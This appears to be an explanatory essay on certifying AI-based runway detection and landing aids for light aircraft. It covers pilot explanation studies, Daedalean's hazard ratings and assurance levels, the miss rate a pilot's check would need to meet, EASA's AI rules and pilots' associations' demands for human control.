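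The two groups did not differ significantly in trust, except on one question in the second of two sessions, when pilots with explanations were more likely to say they had enough information to trust the system adequately (3.78 against 2.67 on average). With so many questions and so few pilots, one difference is weak evidence. Even so, seven of the nine pilots in each group wanted more explanation than they had.

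The pilots' comments on the different kinds of explanation are more useful. They valued the source of the data most, and some of those who didn't have it asked where the weather information came from. Pilots can check a source, much as they can check an outline against a runway. They were unsure what they would gain from a confidence level, and several reasonably thought they would need experience with the system before they could judge what it meant. Several also forgot that they could open the explanations, which suggests that anything a pilot needs in the last two miles of an approach should be on the main screen.

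### Evidence before the verdict

Recent spaceflight experiments have begun to separate these questions. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation in a changing simulation and measures performance, workload, trust, situational awareness and preference. This design can show whether people like and trust an explanation but perform no better with it. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI's help. They did considerably worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the more advanced explanations were particularly helpful then. A pilot would also want explanations most when the picture is unclear, but would have little time to read one late in an approach.

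An alternative is to explain the situation instead of how the software works, so that people do not have to work backwards from a recommendation, as pilots did in the diversion study. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked members of the public to decide whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars. Some first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms near the landing site and the angle of entry, while others went straight to charts of the proposed path. Everyone decided before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their decision.

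Srivastava and colleagues ran two online studies of 90 people each. In one, the AI was always right about the path. In the other, it was right 60 per cent of the time and failed under a particular condition that participants weren't told about. They report that people who saw the background first made better decisions both before and after seeing the AI's answer, were better at working out when it failed, and placed their trust in it more accurately. The participants had no time limit and weren't flying, so the benefit may differ in size in a cockpit. Even so, the result strengthens the case for showing the pilot the airport's layout and the assigned runway before the camera detects anything.

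## How far can a safety case rely on the pilot's check?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer who can count on the pilot to catch the software's mistakes does not have to develop the software as rigorously. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed the hazards of Daedalean's landing system both as an aid to a pilot and as part of an aircraft that lands by itself, so their results show how much difference the pilot makes. They include the autonomous version only as an example.

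### What the hazard analysis assumes about the pilot

In a hazard analysis, engineers list what a system does, work out how each function could fail and rate the effect. A minor failure adds slightly to the crew's workload, while a major one takes away a large part of the safety margin. Hazardous failures are worse still, and catastrophic ones can kill people. These are the team's main ratings:

| Failure | With a pilot | Without a pilot |
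|---|---|---|
| The system marks something that is not a runway | Minor | Not listed |
| The system cannot detect runways and gives no alert | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance stops without an alert | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance is wrong and the system gives an alert | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance is wrong without an alert | Major | Catastrophic |
| The system stops monitoring itself | Major | Catastrophic |

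The team then sets a design assurance level for each function. Guidance and monitoring both need level C with a pilot and level A without one. Runway detection needs only level D either way.

A false runway detection counts as a minor failure because the system shows the crew a thumbnail of what it has found. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the crew to see that the thumbnail does not match the real runway and to land by eye. But the database match removes false runways that are not near a real one, so the crew is more likely to be shown a taxiway than a river. A river would be easy to reject from a thumbnail, while a taxiway is much harder.

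In the analysis of wrong guidance without an alert, the guidance seems correct to the crew, but they are also supposed to detect its erratic behaviour by looking outside. Both can be true if the needle looks normal at first and then starts to jump. But if the runway slope in the database is wrong, the needle stays steady and the outline fits, so the pilot would see nothing erratic.

The team also drew a fault tree for this failure, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that could cause it. The causes include locking on to the wrong runway or to something that is not a runway, and wrong runway dimensions in the database. Pilots appear in the tree only as a possible cause, because they might select the wrong runway. Their ability to catch errors affects the severity rating instead, so nobody has to estimate how often pilots would succeed.

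The tree also makes level D seem lenient for runway detection. If the detector marks a taxiway as a runway and the pilot accepts it, a minor failure becomes a major one. Level D is therefore easier to defend if the pilot or the database match reliably stops such errors.

Every rating in the version with a pilot assumes daylight and good visibility. The flight manual can limit the aid to those conditions, but a pilot could still use it at dusk. The ratings also assume that the pilot looks, can see the error, and has enough time and height to correct the approach. Skitka's students and the pilots who counted aircraft with plain boxes mostly went along with a faulty aid. Recognising a runway in daylight is easier than either task, but these results are a good reason not to assume that the pilot always catches the error.

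### How often could the pilot miss an error?

The calculation in this part shows how reliable the pilot's check would have to be if it were the only thing preventing a major failure from becoming a catastrophic one. It is the author's own illustration and does not come from Daedalean or the FAA.

The FAA's advisory circular on safety assessment for small aeroplanes, AC 23.1309-1E, limits how often a failure may occur, by severity and class of aircraft. For a light aircraft with one piston engine, such as the Cessna in the Florida tests, a major failure may occur no more than about once in 10,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a million. If the system gives wrong guidance once in 10,000 flight hours and every error the pilot misses causes a fatal crash, the pilot can miss at most one error in 100 to stay within the catastrophic limit.

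| Class of aircraft | Major limit (flight hours per failure) | Catastrophic limit (flight hours per failure) | Highest miss rate | Planted errors needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 pounds | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Over 6,000 pounds | 100,000 | 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
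| Commuter aircraft | 100,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The last column shows roughly how many planted errors pilots would have to catch, without missing any, to demonstrate the rate with 95 per cent confidence. A pilot who has caught one planted error will be watching for the next, so ideally each pilot would face only one. The trial for the lightest aircraft would then need 300 pilots, about four times as many as took part in the aircraft-counting study. The trial for commuter aircraft would need 30,000, which is not feasible.

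The required miss rate is too strict if some missed errors are harmless. If only one missed error in ten would end in a crash, the pilot could miss ten times as many. However, the calculation also assumes that all errors are equally easy to see. Suppose the pilot catches every error visible in the overlay, but one error in 20 is not visible there, and he catches only half of those by other means. He then misses one error in 40 overall, which is above the limit for the lightest aircraft. Training him to compare the outline with the runway more carefully would not help, because he already catches every error that the comparison can reveal.

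A separate check by software could help more. If comparing the computed position with GPS caught nine in ten of the errors that would otherwise reach the pilot, the pilot could miss one in ten of the rest and the system would still meet the target for the lightest aircraft. This works only if the two checks tend to fail on different errors. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the autonomous version needs an independent monitor like this, but judging by this calculation, the version with a pilot would probably benefit from one too.

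### What the assurance level asks of a neural network

An assurance level governs how engineers develop a function, but does not itself measure how often the function fails. Engineers can trace each requirement for ordinary software to the code that meets it and review that code, but for a neural network they also have to control the training examples.

Daedalean and EASA devised a process for this, which they call W-shaped because it adds a second V to the V-shaped diagram of conventional development. Engineers specify which conditions the data must cover and divide the data into training, validation and test sets. They keep the test set away from the developers, so that nobody can tune the network to it. After training, they test the network, move it to the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the move can change its behaviour. Finally, they check independently that everyone used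 the data as planned.

The data for the Visual Landing System still had gaps. The team divided the range of aircraft positions in which the system should work into 1,000 cells and found training or validation data in about 700. The empty cells are positions that are dangerous to fly and therefore hard to photograph, such as those both steeply above the runway and well off to one side. A pilot there would be busy correcting the approach or going around, so his check is a poor substitute for the missing data.

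### Why a runway display is Level 1A

EASA also classifies AI by how the machine and the human divide the work. *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) lists the six levels in EASA's 2023 scheme. The landing examples in this table are illustrations and don't come from EASA.

| Level | What the AI does | Example in landing |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Augments the human | Draws a box around each runway |
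| 1B | Helps the human decide and choose an action | Recommends a runway or a go-around |
| 2A | Cooperates with the human | Flies an approach the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Collaborates with the human | Works out a new plan with the pilot and shares the tasks |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but the human can override it | Lands by itself while someone supervises |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and the human cannot override it | Lands after the pilot has collapsed |

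EASA used Daedalean's runway display as a worked example of Level 1A. The display adds to what the pilot can perceive, and the pilot still chooses the runway, decides whether to land and flies the aircraft. Daedalean's later plan to turn the guidance into steering cues would arguably move it towards 1B, because the cues suggest an action. Asking the pilot to confirm the runway would not keep a system at Level 1 if the aircraft then landed by itself, because the system would be doing far more than augmenting the pilot.

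A safety case needs both the EASA level and the hazard analysis, because the level does not show how bad a failure could be. Balduzzi and colleagues, for example, place the runway aid at Level 1 but rate the severity of undetected wrong guidance from it as major.

In concept papers, which set out its thinking before it makes rules, EASA asks designers to identify which outputs the user needs explained. The explanation should be clear, arrive in time to be useful, and help the user judge whether the output is appropriate. The system should also alert the user when it is operating in unsafe conditions. An outline on the runway meets the request for an explanation well because the pilot can judge it by looking, but a guidance needle by itself does not meet that request.

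Over-reliance is the human-factors concern closest to the pilot's check. In November 2025 slides on turning its earlier objectives into rules, EASA moved over-reliance to the part on human factors, and moved interaction with the AI to the part on explainability. Human factors seems a sensible place for over-reliance, because designers can test for it by including wrong runways among those they ask pilots to confirm.

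### Where the new rules stand in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, they cover Level 1 assistance and Level 2 human-AI teaming, and the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon were in the group that helped develop them.

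EASA's first proposal is a general framework. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A company seeking approval for a runway display can use the first proposal as a guide to what EASA is likely to want, but the final wording may differ.

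EASA (2026) also released a new draft of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations with a remote human or none at all. Hayes and Skogstad, citing EASA, give 2035 as the earliest likely date for Level 3 applications. So for the next few years, most applicants in Europe will probably be writing safety cases that include a pilot.

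In the United States, the FAA and NASA are considering an approach called Overarching Properties as an alternative way to approve software that existing standards do not suit. The developer has to argue that a product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the specification captures what the users need.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the specification requires under foreseeable conditions.
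- **Innocuity:** anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm.

Paul and colleagues applied this to their hypothetical runway alignment system in July 2026, after a trial on a level D function, whose failure would have only minor effects. They chose the harder case to see whether the arguments would still hold when a failure would be more serious. The FAA sponsored the work, but the report does not represent FAA policy.

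Arguments of this type could make reliance on the pilot easier to examine. Each premise has its own evidence, and a developer who relied on the pilot would have to include a premise such as "the pilot will notice an outline on the wrong runway". A reviewer could then ask which pilots had done this, and in what conditions. The same assumption is much easier to overlook in a severity rating.

### Rules that already apply to crew checks

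Regulators can already ask such questions without AI-specific rules. For large aeroplanes, the European rule CS 25.1302 and its American counterpart, 14 CFR 25.1302, require manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely do every task the equipment is meant for. The equipment must give crews clear information, behave predictably and let them intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage the mistakes they can reasonably be expected to make.

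If a safety case relies on the pilot to check an outline, that check is one of those tasks. The manufacturer would have to show that the pilot has time to look and that the picture is large and sharp enough, which Daedalean's thumbnail probably is not. These rules do not directly cover a light aircraft like the Cessna, but the same questions apply.

EASA's rules for landing in poor visibility cover a closer match to the runway overlay, head-up displays that show a sensor's picture of the scene ahead, such as an infrared image, over the outside view. The pilot must be able to recognise when the picture is misaligned badly enough to prevent a required manoeuvre. The pilot must also be able to remove the picture without letting go of the main controls, which would be useful for a runway overlay too.

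A note limits the requirement on misalignment to cases that the system can detect, so the rule does not make the pilot responsible for finding errors that the system cannot detect. Applied to a runway overlay, the requirement would cover an outline that the software had identified as unreliable, but not a wrong slope in the database.

The same rules include a good precedent for testing the pilot's check. Some head-up displays show a cue for when to raise the nose just before touchdown. EASA expects crews to detect a faulty cue by looking outside, so its guidance calls for simulator tests of such failures with a representative range of crews. The tests should cover day and night, the lowest visibility the manufacturer wants approved, and runways of different sizes with different lighting. A runway detector could undergo much the same tests, with false runways and shifted outlines as the failures.

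The result of a test could depend on which pilots take part. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), by the manufacturers' association GAMA, grew out of reviews of the 737 MAX accidents. A committee that reviewed the FAA's certification process had recommended testing several types of failure with trained pilots who resemble the product's eventual users. According to GAMA, existing guidance already calls for representative pilots but does not explain in detail how to select them.

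Manufacturers' test pilots are convenient but unrepresentative. They have usually flown many types of aircraft and are often trained to spot weaknesses in a cockpit's design, so they may well notice an odd outline that an ordinary pilot would accept. GAMA considers pilots who work for operators, such as airlines, generally the closest match to the eventual users. It recommends considering experience, training, previous aircraft, language and physical build when choosing pilots, but acknowledges that a representative group can be expensive and hard to assemble.

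Even airline pilots could be the wrong group to test a landing aid for light aircraft, because many of its users would be private owners, some of whom fly only a few hours a month. A trial should include these owners, preferably in the aircraft type they normally fly. It should also include pilots who have used the aid for months, because newcomers haven't had time to form the habit of accepting its boxes.

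GAMA distinguishes evaluations, which can use an early version of the display, from tests, which need equipment that matches the final design and usually take place in front of the authority. A developer who relies on the pilot's check should use an early evaluation to measure how many errors pilots miss. If they miss too many, there is still time to add a monitor or develop the guidance to a higher level.

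### Who should have the last word?

Pilots' associations want a human to make the decision, not just check it. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint statement, European pilots (ECA) and the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA) argue that an AI system should offer pilots options and never a fixed outcome. It should also show how it selected the options and how confident it is. The associations say pilots should choose among the options or reject them all, start any action themselves, and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output.

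A display that marks several runways and waits for the pilot to select one fits this position well. A system that lands the aircraft when the pilot has collapsed does not, because nobody would be able to choose. An AI version of the F-16's automatic pull-up doesn't fit either, because it has to act when the pilot hasn't responded.

The associations also reject "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or trace. A strict reading of this would probably exclude the network behind Daedalean's outline. The pilot can check the outline without understanding the network, but that check does not meet the associations' demand that investigators be able to understand, after a failure, how the system works.

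ECA and IFALPA want pilots' trust in AI to be based on certification, training and an accurate understanding of a system's limits, and they expect pilots to challenge its outputs when necessary. This is close to what a safety case needs from the pilot, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that telling pilots to challenge the system will not be enough.

A log of which boxes pilots accepted, and which later proved wrong, would be better evidence of how well the pilot's check works than a simulator trial. But the pilots' associations want developers to use pilots' data only with the pilots' collective consent, protection against punishment and, where the data has commercial value, payment. Without an agreement, a developer might have to estimate the miss rate from a few hundred simulated approaches when thousands of real ones were available.

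Developers who want to rely less on the pilot point to pilots' mistakes. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a European report which found that 41 per cent of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, with human error involved in roughly 20 per cent. The report ranks perception as the highest human risk factor. They also cite a figure that more than 90 per cent of accidents happen in visual conditions, and conclude that a system that reduced human error in landing could significantly improve safety.

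The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because light aircraft do most of their flying in visual conditions. But the ranking of perception is a problem for the developers' own safety case. If pilots' perception is the main human weakness in landing, it is also a weak safeguard against the software's mistakes. A pilot using the software can still be safer than a pilot alone if the pilot and the software tend to make different mistakes. To find out, a trial would have to compare pilots with and without the aid, and count the accidents the aid would cause as well as those it would prevent.

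Airbus Acubed is aiming for an airliner that can land itself almost anywhere without navigation equipment at the airport. According to Future Transport News, Daedalean also saw its landing aid as a step towards full autonomy. Years of safe flights with pilots would not be enough to justify full autonomy, because the pilots might have corrected some of the software's errors without anyone recording them. The guidance function would also have to move from level C to level A.

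The developers' case is strongest when no pilot can check anything. Paul and colleagues give the example of Helios Airways Flight 522, whose crew became incapacitated in August 2005. A confirmation prompt would be useless on such a flight, but even an automatic landing system well short of level A could be better than nothing, provided it could not take over by mistake during a normal flight.

Other developers prefer to leave decisions with the crew. Kairós Aeroespacial, whose cockpit assistant was a finalist in a competition at EASA's 2026 AI conference, says the pilot remains the decision-maker. The assistant organises information, compares options and flags uncertainty. According to Ryan, Kairós wants the crew to be able to trace the assistant's reasoning.

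American law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. The ten experts Hayes and Skogstad interviewed disagreed about who should be responsible when AI takes on more of the work. One would hold the designer responsible for an AI component, as for any other engineered part. Another thought pilots and controllers must keep an active role in safety even if they mostly supervise.

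A confirmation button could sharpen this dispute. A developer might point out that the pilot accepted the runway, while the pilot might reply that he had ten seconds, a small picture and a system that had been right on his last 900 approaches. ECA and IFALPA warn that unclear liability can lead people to protect themselves instead of choosing the best outcome. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a system showed its user at any moment. For a runway display, this would mean recording the picture and the outline as well as the button press, so that investigators could judge whether the pilot had a fair chance of seeing the mistake.
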